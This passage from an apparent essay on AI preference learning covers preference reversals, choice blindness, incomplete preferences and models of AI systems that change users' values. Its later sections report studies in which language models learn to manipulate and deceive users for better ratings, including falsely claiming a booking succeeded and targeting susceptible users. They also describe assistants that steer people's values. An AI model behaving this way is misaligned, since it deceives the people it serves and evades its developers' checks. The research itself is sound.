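Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether two ways of asking about the same bets produce the same ranking. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The safe bet is worth $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94.

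In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No real money was at stake. If both answers came from the same underlying values, someone who chose the safe bet should have asked more for it. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

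Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals. Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5 per cent of cases, and chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet in only 3.1 per cent. Under the model of random slips that Lichtenstein and Slovic tested, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether their choices and prices conflicted or agreed.

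Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the poor odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. A second experiment, which asked for buying prices, supported this explanation. Students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent of the time when it carried the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on their prices.

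In a third experiment, 14 students considered every answer three times and then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Six always made the predicted reversal and five sometimes did. The researchers then tried to talk these 11 out of it, if necessary by showing them how they could lose money. Suppose someone values the long shot at $7.50 and the safe bet at $3.90, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $7.50, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.90. She has lost $3.60 without playing either bet, and her answers imply that she should be willing to do it again.

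Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the trick philosophers call a money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they really felt. The nine who changed an answer may have realised what they had wanted all along, or they may have picked an answer just to stop the contradiction.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to show that the effect was irrelevant to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations and designed experiments to rule many of them out. Choices of the safe bet led to a reversal 56 per cent of the time among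 participants paid a flat fee, and 70 per cent of the time among those who played for real money. Theorists have since questioned whether that measure shows that incentives strengthened the effect, but incentives clearly did not remove it. Collins and James (2015) also describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes of method.

An assistant that learned from choices would therefore give many of these people the safe bet, while one that learned from prices would give them the long shot. Neither kind of data alone would reveal the conflict. RLHF usually collects comparisons, so it records the choices but not the conflicting prices.

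### Defending choices they did not make

People are also unreliable at reporting their own preferences. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26 per cent of these swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Many explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

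Most people don't care much which of two strangers is prettier, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions. They had 160 people fill in a survey on a clipboard that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

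Someone who misses a swap may still have a view, but have trusted the experimenter or stopped paying attention. Participants also caught some of the reversals, which they could not have done if they had no opinions beyond the answers on the form. But Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that people who had received the wrong face became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again, so the swap affected their preferences as well as their explanations. If Ruth's assistant misstates what she said in March and asks her to explain it, she may come to believe the explanation she gives.

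### Whether experience uncovers stable preferences

Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996 to explain these results. People facing an unfamiliar task respond impulsively and without looking far ahead. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, their choices become more consistent and start to reflect what they want. Eventually they also take into account that other people are behaving sensibly. According to Plott, the students who reversed their preferences had stable ones all along but needed experience to find them.

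Some evidence supports this. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect preference reversals in market and non-market settings. According to Collins and James, they made reversals less common. When participants repeated an auction several times, prices gradually came into line with choices.

Even when people's answers become consistent, they may not have discovered what they already valued. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions tend to move their bids towards the prices they have just seen. Bids could therefore converge because people learn the going price. Researchers can test for this by running the same auction in several groups that start from different prices. If all the groups reach the same valuation, the experience has probably helped people discover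 what they value, but if each group settles near its own starting price, the auction created the stability.

Plott's hypothesis is most plausible for things people do often and can judge quickly, such as buying lunch, and least plausible for a choice like Ruth's.

### Expecting to stay the same

Gilbert and Wilson, who studied how people forecast their feelings, worked with Jordi Quoidbach to test whether people also foresee changes in themselves. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), they surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 30-year-olds expected their values to change less over the next decade than 40-year-olds said theirs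 had changed since 30.

In another of their studies, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Other participants said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The gap in the surveys could also arise if people exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality against a survey that measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and people's predictions still fell short of the change it recorded. They had no such check for values. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to become more or less traditional will give her present score as her best guess, even if she is sure it will change. This explains the concert prices less well, since a person who expected her tastes to change should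 have offered less.

Ruth may therefore be too confident if she tells the assistant that her friends will matter just as much to her in ten years. An assistant that asks her again every year doesn't have to rely on that prediction, but it can't find out what she will value later before she decides whether to move.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't decide in the usual way whether to have certain experiences. She calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like before having it and it changes what they care about. Her main example in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is having a first child.

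1. A person chooses rationally by comparing how good the possible outcomes of each option would be for her, weighted by their probability.
2. How good it would be for her to have a child depends largely on what having one would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has one.
4. She therefore can't value that outcome in advance or make the comparison.
5. Having a child may also change her deepest preferences. Even if she could predict how happy she would be as a parent, she would not know whether to judge that life by her present preferences or by the ones she would acquire.

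Paul concludes that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child based on what they expect it to be like. She thinks people can still decide on other grounds, such as wanting to discover who they would become.

Many people would reject the second premise for their own case, because they want children out of duty or to continue a family. Paul's conclusion doesn't apply to those decisions. The fourth premise is more doubtful. Paul accepts that nobody needs to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be bad, and a person considering parenthood can talk to parents and read surveys of them. Paul replies that averages don't show how a particular person would respond, and that relying on them means setting aside one's own view of one's future.

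The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that she can treat the value of parenthood as another uncertainty. If she thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5, its expected value is 4, and she can calculate this without imagining what parenthood would be like. This seems to answer the fourth premise. An AI system with records of many thousands of parents might also supply better probabilities than her imagination.

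It doesn't answer the fifth. Suppose that Ruth now scores life in Leeds at 6 and life in Bristol at 4, but that five years in Bristol would change her so much that she would score it at 9. If she stayed, her values and her score for Leeds would remain the same. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes averaging over a person's past, present and future selves. If Ruth gives her later self a weight of w and her present self the rest, Bristol is worth

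4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

This is more than 6 if w is above 0.4. A system could have every other number in the calculation and still be unable to advise her, because nothing she does reveals how much her later self ought to count. Adding the scores also requires assuming that a 9 from the later Ruth means the same as a 9 from the present one. The choice of w and the equivalence of the scores are both normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

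### Learning values or changing them

Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it" is describing an update, a discovery about what they prefer, while "I used to care about winning, and now I don't" describes a change. The same experience can cause both. For example, someone who eats durian every day for a week learns what it tastes like and also gets used to the smell.

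People seem to learn about their values by treating their feelings as evidence, which they sometimes reject as misleading. A music lover who feels nothing at a concert because she has flu will blame the flu rather than decide that she no longer values music. This doesn't show that the value exists apart from her feelings. She could equally describe herself as someone who values music only when she is well, and it is hard to think of any later feeling that would show which description was right.

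Abdel Sadek and colleagues model someone who is still learning what she likes. Her true reward function stays fixed while her estimate of it changes. In the more favourable of their two cases, they assume that the total error in her estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. For example, if the total after T choices is at most √T, her average error is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. Because her average error shrinks, the observer can safely use her whole record. In this example, the observer's uncertainty about what she currently thinks contributes more to the guaranteed limit on its error than her own uncertainty about what she likes.

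If a person's values change, using the whole record of her choices can mislead. Suppose a film viewer enjoys documentaries more than thrillers by 2 units for her first 500 films, then enjoys thrillers more by 2 units for the next 500. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she picks documentaries 88 per cent of the time at first and 12 per cent later. Over the whole record she picks each genre equally often, so an observer who matches those frequencies concludes that she likes them equally, which was never true.

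An observer could use only her recent choices, but that would discard useful evidence if she had been learning all along. Her choices don't show whether she was learning or her values were changing, because a viewer who spent 500 films wrongly expecting to prefer documentaries would leave the same record as one whose tastes changed. Ratings she gave at the time would help, because if she enjoyed the early documentaries as much as she expected, she wasn't mistaken about them. Ratings work better for films than for friendship, since Ruth values her friends for more than the enjoyment they give her. The distinction also matters for an assistant, because suggesting new experiences helps someone who is learning but may change the values of someone who isn't.

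### Options that a person does not rank

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, which means that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference means the two options are exactly equal to her, so any improvement to one of them, however small, should make her prefer it.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would also taste better than the coffee. But she may reasonably judge that it doesn't, in which case the coffee and the first tea were not equally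 good.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the same test to a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, he would prefer this improved version of joining to the original, but still not to staying. Wang calls such options incommensurable. Chang instead says they are on a par, because she thinks people can compare them. Both descriptions pose the same problem for a method that gives each option a single score.

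Some philosophers reply that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. That is hard to believe about the drinks, since she is the authority on how they taste to her now. It is more plausible for careers, where there is much that people don't know. But Wang argues that the student's choice would still be hard even if he could predict exactly what would happen to the war effort and his mother. Others think "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Chang replies that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but a person who picked a career that way would feel she had left the real question open.

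Hard choices aren't always important. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Tossing a coin is a sensible way to settle that, but it would be a strange way for Sartre's student to decide.

### What a standard model does with a gap

RLHF developers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option i a score sᵢ, and the probability that a person picks i over j is

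P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scores. When the scores are equal, she picks each option half the time.

Suppose A is the job in Bristol, A+ is the same job with a slightly higher salary, and B is staying in Leeds. Ruth picks A+ over A 95 per cent of the time. She doesn't rank B against either of them, so when the form makes her choose between B and one of the others, she picks each option half the time. No set of scores fits these answers. The two even splits require all three options to have the same score, but the 95 per cent requires A+ to score about 2.94 more than A.

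The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the answers most probable. If Ruth has compared each pair equally often, those scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

| Comparison | Ruth's choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The model underestimates the strength of the one preference she has and attributes to her two that she doesn't. More answers to the same questions won't change this. If she never compares A+ with B, the error is larger, but her answers don't reveal it because the model fits the other two comparisons perfectly. It predicts that she would pick A+ over B 95 per cent of the time.

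Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the learner, because she sometimes reverses her choice. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to a person it models as irrational. A form that doesn't allow the answer "I can't say" could therefore make a machine less likely to let her stop it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learner has to stop assuming that preferences are complete.

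A defender of complete preferences could answer that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong only about the noise, because people may judge two versions of one job accurately but two different lives badly. Suppose that A+ is worth 1 more to Ruth than A, with B halfway between them. If her errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 when she compares the two Bristol offers and 10 when she compares cities, she will pick A+ over A 95 per cent of the time and A+ over B 52 per cent of the time. It would take very many comparisons to distinguish this from a gap in her preferences, and the assistant should act differently in the two cases. If her errors are the problem, A+ really is better for her than B, and the assistant should steer her towards it.

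Letting people answer "neither" would help separate the two, but the model has to be able to use that answer. One approach treats two options as tied whenever their scores differ by no more than some threshold. This can handle Ruth's three options. With scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for A+, and a threshold of 1.5, A+ beats A and both tie with B.

It fails if Leeds also has an improved version, B+, which she prefers to B but can't rank against A. A+ must then score more than t above A, and B+ more than t above B, so the two gaps add up to more than 2t. But

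(A+ − A) + (B+ − B) = (A+ − B) + (B+ − A)

and the ties mean that neither gap on the right can be more than t. The two sides can't be equal, so no scores work.

### Which methods can leave options unranked

A learner can represent a gap by keeping several reward functions and ranking one option above another only when all of them agree. Suppose Ruth is willing to give career a weight between 30 and 70 per cent, and her options score as follows for career and friends.

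| Option | Career | Friends | Career weighted 30% | Career weighted 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Bristol) | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| A+ (Bristol, higher salary) | 11 | 2 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| B (Leeds) | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

A+ beats A at either weight, but whether B beats them depends on the weight. This is the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model could not fit. Somebody still has to decide the range of weights, and Ruth may be no surer of its limits than she was of the choice.

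A machine in an assistance game also considers several reward functions, but it treats them as guesses about a single true one and averages their scores. If it gives the two weights in the table equal probability, it ranks A and B as equal and A+ above both, so a small pay rise decides where Ruth should live. The machine's uncertainty about her preferences therefore can't represent a gap in the preferences themselves.

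The usual forms of IRL and RLHF need a complete ranking of options because they assign every option one number. They also need a stable ranking because they fit one function to all of a person's answers and treat any change over time as noise. Designers could let the function vary with time so that a system could follow changes in the person's values, but they would still have to decide whether it should serve the person's earlier or later values.

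Wang examines another approach, Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if some other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. It needs no weights, but it can't distinguish options that a person finds incommensurable from options she finds equal, or even from options where she clearly prefers one. In Wang's example, it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because each is better than the other in some respect.

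An approval-directed system needs less from its overseer than the other methods do, because it uses her ratings of the actions available now and her values don't have to stay the same for years. It still needs a complete ranking of those actions if it always takes the highest-rated one, and her ratings may depend on how it asks for them. Its designers could let her decline to rank two actions and have the system leave that choice to her.

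Handing the choice back suits Ruth, who can take a month to think about it. Wang points out that people often resolve hard choices by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options, and doubts that machines can do the same unless they are free to modify their own objectives. But Wang also argues that leaving hard choices to a human is not enough in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, constantly has to choose a path, trading safety against comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights in advance by trying them in test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

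## Serving values that the system can change

An assistant that hands a hard choice back to Ruth still talks to her while she decides, and what it says may change what she wants. Suppose its developers train it to maximise her satisfaction over the coming year. It can raise her satisfaction by helping her towards a life she would like better, or by making her content with the one she has. If it praises her flat and her friends every evening and never mentions work, she may stop wanting the job in Bristol, which would make her easier to satisfy.

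This can happen without anyone intending it. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and the score depends partly on the person's values, so training will also reinforce behaviour that raises the score by changing those values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly urging her to eat well, so it supports her old habits. The Alice who made the request might have been horrified by this, but by the end she is truly satisfied, so her final ratings won't reveal a problem.

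### A reward function inside the model

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP). The world is in some state and the system takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the system receives a reward given by a function that never changes.

Carroll and colleagues replace this with a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person can change as well as the world. The model has world states s, actions a and cognitive states θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which gives the person's ratings while she is in that state. One rule governs how the world and the person change:

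T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world goes from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. Because the action affects θ′, the system can affect the ratings it will later receive.

A person's cognitive state, θ, includes everything that affects her ratings, including her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current reward-learning methods can't separate her preferences from the other influences on her ratings. A lie that raises her ratings and an experience that deepens her values both count as changes in θ.

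A problem is "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to choose whose ratings count. They still face this choice if they treat θ as one more feature of the world, because they must decide which version of the person supplies the reward at each step.

In the model, a policy influences a person if it makes her reward functions develop differently than if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences her, even if only as a side effect.

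### Two periods and three

Suppose a woman uses a news app. If the app does not influence her, she rates each period 6. If it does, she rates the first period 1, because she still has her old values and dislikes what she sees. Her values then change, and she rates each later period 9. She would rate every one of these influenced periods, including the first, as 1 by her old values and 9 by her final values.

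| Values that rate the periods | Two periods, left alone | Two periods, influenced | Three periods, left alone | Three periods, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 12 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Her final values | 12 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Her values in each period | 12 | 10 | 18 | 19 |

The system should leave her alone if it judges by her initial values, but influence her if it judges by her final values. If it uses the rating she gives each period at the time, the answer depends on how many periods it counts. Over n periods, the ratings total 1 + 9(n − 1) with influence and 6n without it, so influence gives the higher total whenever n is at least 3. Over ten periods, the totals are 82 with influence and 60 without.

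She objects to the influence only once, but the higher ratings continue for as long as she uses the app. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible reward functions and no way back to the original one. A system that adds up ratings as they come will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average without it.

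That 19 is more than 18 shows that the influence is good for her only if the scores of her old and new selves are comparable, as Pettigrew's averaging also assumes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adding such scores together leads the system to do what neither version of a person wants. In her original state, she rates a period 5 if the system leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. In her changed state, she gives 25 and 20. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone. But over three periods, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence moves her into a state in which she gives higher marks to everything.

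Carroll and colleagues would rather respect a judgement that all her selves share, though someone committed to adding up the ratings might still say that she is better off in the state with higher ratings. She also can't protect herself by giving the influence an enormous negative rating, because her new self could give it an enormous positive one.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give a system when values can change. The table applies each to the three-period example, assuming that the woman's values would have stayed the same without the app.

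| Objective | Ratings that count | Three-period example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values in each period | Influences her | Permits unwanted influence |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | Influences her | Permits even more unwanted influence |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | Leaves her alone | Fixes her values in place, and can still permit unwanted influence |
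| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the system | Leaves her alone | Can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values in each period, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves her alone | Forbids nearly all action |
| Myopic reward | Her present values, one period ahead | Leaves her alone | Permits influence that pays off at once |
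| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Permits any influence that those values favour |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have | Leaves her alone | Forbids nearly all action |

Under simplifying assumptions, several of these resemble methods already in use. A recommender that learns from clicks over a long period comes close to real-time reward, since people click according to their values at the time. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. It also resembles myopic reward, because raters usually judge one answer at a time. Learning a reward function once and then training a system on it over long conversations is close to initial reward.

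Initial reward can give a system reason to change a person, even though her later ratings don't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will hate it. He initially rates being a poet highly, so the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then rates every period −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition. Under real-time reward, the system leaves him alone.

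ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system picks one that can't be improved under one of those reward functions without scoring worse under another. This can allow the system to influence the person. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and staying stuck is the worst result under every reward function Taylor could come to have. The system may therefore encourage either career.

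Agreement like this is rare. In the news app example, the woman's old self gives the influence 3 against 18, so she vetoes it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes the test, so the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. The problem may also get worse as systems become more persuasive, because the test gives a veto to every self the system could produce. A system able to turn Taylor into someone who despised both careers would have to satisfy that Taylor too. Carroll and colleagues respond that if no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

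### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

None of the eight objectives works in every case, and Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any other would. In one of their examples, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates a period without them 10 and a period with them −100. If the app shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates periods with them 100 and periods without them −100.

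In another, Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. In this state, she rates a period without a nudge 10 and a period with one −100. After a nudge she has more energy, and then rates a period with a nudge 100 and a period without one −100.

The two problems are mathematically identical. Maximizing either real-time or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and gets Diana off the sofa (for real-time reward, once the horizon reaches three periods). Under ParetoUD, the system leaves both as they are. No rule based only on the ratings and how they change can make the system leave Bob as he is but nudge Diana.

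One objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false or that Diana may have said last week that she wanted to exercise more. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant from people, especially as ratings. Designers who added these facts would also have to decide that false beliefs disqualify Bob's new ratings and that Diana's resolution last week outranks her tiredness. These are the kind of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found could not be inferred from any amount of behaviour.

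### What experiments have measured

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what a recommender showed them. They trained a model on records of past use to estimate each user's hidden tastes and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then penalised recommenders for moving tastes outside a range the researchers treated as safe, such as the tastes users would have developed without interference. The penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

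In this experiment, the researchers could measure changes in preferences directly because they had programmed the preferences and how they changed. The experiment shows that the incentive exists in such a system and that a penalty can counteract it, but it can't show how easily a recommender changes what real people value.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. In one task, a model claimed that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of 50 conversations would, on average, see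 one with a susceptible user.

The researchers also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some tasks but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. These experiments changed the model's behaviour. A false claim about a booking changes a user's beliefs and her rating, but the result doesn't require her values to change.

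Experiments with real people have mostly measured opinions, beliefs or behaviour. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several. In a randomised experiment, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing. Short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that change, which is the reverse of what happened to Bob, but it depends on the same ability to change minds.

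The June 2026 study *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are better evidence that persuasion affects behavior than stated opinions are. But people may donate because they have learned something about the charity, or because refusing is awkward, without caring any more about its cause.

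Platforms can also affect people without presenting arguments. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what they saw changed the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The first result is about behaviour, while the second covers a mix of behaviour, attitudes and mood.

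To detect a change in values, researchers would need to rule out a change in beliefs. They could have one group talk to an AI system for some months, give the same facts to a comparison group, and later ask both groups to make the same trade-offs, say between income and time with friends. A lasting difference would suggest that the system had changed what people cared about. AI systems can probably change many people's beliefs and behaviour, but without such evidence it is less clear how far they can change what people value.

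### Comparing with a life without the system

One remedy is to let a system change a person only in ways she would have changed without it. Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and the 2022 recommender study all use some version of this baseline.

The baseline requires a definition of doing nothing. This is easy for a personal trainer that can stay silent, but harder for a news app that has to show something, since any selection will influence its readers. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and clickbait as influence, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of default determines which changes count as influence, so a company that made clickbait its default could describe the resulting change in readers as natural.

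Even with an honest default, people's values may not develop well when a system leaves them alone. A therapy chatbot or a tutor is useful partly because it changes people in ways they wouldn't have changed otherwise. Holding a system strictly to the baseline rules out that help, and allowing departures from it requires a further standard for telling good changes from bad ones.

### Shortening the horizon

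Another remedy is to make the system plan less far ahead. In the three-period example, limiting the app to two periods is enough to protect the user. A short horizon can also prevent a system from learning any kind of influence that takes many steps.

But some kinds of influence raise a system's ratings immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline earns a higher rating now but makes the reader distrust the app later. A system that plans only one period ahead chooses the headline, while one that plans further ahead avoids it because the loss of trust lowers its later ratings. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to benefit from encouraging addiction, so removing one kind of influence may introduce another.

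It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose each video separately but score it by how long the person is likely to keep watching afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, if engineers regularly retrain such a recommender on the results of its own choices, its behaviour will converge on that of a system that plans for the whole session. Engineers who choose the measure of success therefore also determine how far ahead the system plans, perhaps without realising it, and their employer may profit from keeping people watching.

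### Limiting how much a person changes

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often desirable, since schools and public health campaigns also shape what people want. They propose that a system try to improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that keep certain harms within set limits.

One limit concerns conflict between layers of preference, from short-term wants to goals, commitments and values. If D measures how strongly these layers disagree at time t, the system must satisfy

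Σ γᵗ · D(t) ≤ ε

where γ sets how much later conflict counts and ε is the most conflict allowed in total. For example, an assistant that kept encouraging Ruth to work longer hours to support a family she then never saw would build up conflict and eventually break the limit.

A system could also meet this limit by removing one side of the conflict. If Ruth stopped caring about her friends, her wish for a career would no longer conflict with anything. Kanwal and Tran's second limit, reflective endorsement, may not prevent this. It caps how dissatisfied a person can be with what happened, judged by her final preferences. In the news app example, the woman's new self rates every influenced period 9, so she may have no complaint. This test has the same weakness as final reward. Kanwal and Tran intend these limits to be used with others, including a bound on manipulation, but designers have to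 choose a measure and a tolerance for each one.

Designers might instead limit the speed of change, so that people have time to notice and object. But small changes add up. If the weight Ruth gives to friendship could fall by up to 2 per cent a week, it could still fall by 65 per cent in a year. A limit on the total change would stop this, but it would also stop her from changing that much for good reasons, unless the system could tell which changes it had caused.

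### Asking for consent

Letting people decide how a system may change them seems to give the choice of standard to the right people. On a good day, Diana could tell her trainer to ignore the complaints she makes when she is tired. Russell's proposal that machines learn which processes of change people find acceptable also relies on people's own judgement.

It is difficult to decide which consent counts. Alice agreed in advance that her assistant should refuse her requests for fast food, and later told it to forget the agreement. If the assistant holds her to her first instruction, it has to overrule a competent adult about what she eats. If it always follows her latest instruction, it can gain by persuading her to change it. Asking her afterwards whether she is happy with the change doesn't help, because the change may be what makes her say yes.

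Consent given beforehand also depends on the person understanding what she is agreeing to. She can understand a month of reminders to exercise, and can end them if she dislikes the result. She would find it harder to agree knowingly to a change in what she most cares about, for the reasons L. A. Paul gives about having a child. Consent is therefore most convincing when the change is specific and she can reverse it. Even then, designers decide how the system asks, how often it asks again and whether a later refusal cancels an earlier agreement.

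Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a wish to change or to stay the same. Its reward functions score actions and their effects on the world, so influence counts as desirable only if it scores highly. They suggest letting reward functions also score changes from one set of values to another. That would let Diana say she wants to become more energetic, but two of her selves could still disagree about the change.

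### Fixing present values in place

A system that tries too hard to protect a person's present values may stop her from changing them when she has good reason to. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even though he would later have questioned them.

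Sometimes a system has a reason to actively prevent a person's values from changing. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a robot helps a player who at first cares only about her score and about delivering plates of soup. Each time she carries an onion to the pot, she comes to enjoy that job more. If the robot maximises her initial values, it does better by blocking her from the onions, even when letting her through would raise her score. Relearning her preferences periodically doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a player kept away from onions will keep saying she prefers plates.

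Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study how this might affect a society whose norms are changing. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that gradually updates an estimate of her values. She adapts to the norms around her, while the assistant pulls her back towards its slightly outdated estimate.

Suppose that norms move by v at each step, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate and her values, and she closes a fraction w of the gap between her values and the norms. The assistant's pull has strength p. Once everything is moving at the same speed, the estimate trails her by v/λ, so the assistant holds her back by p · v/λ at each step. To keep up, she has to be far enough behind the norms for their pull to overcome this and still move her by v. Her distance from them is therefore

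v · (λ + p) / (λ · w)

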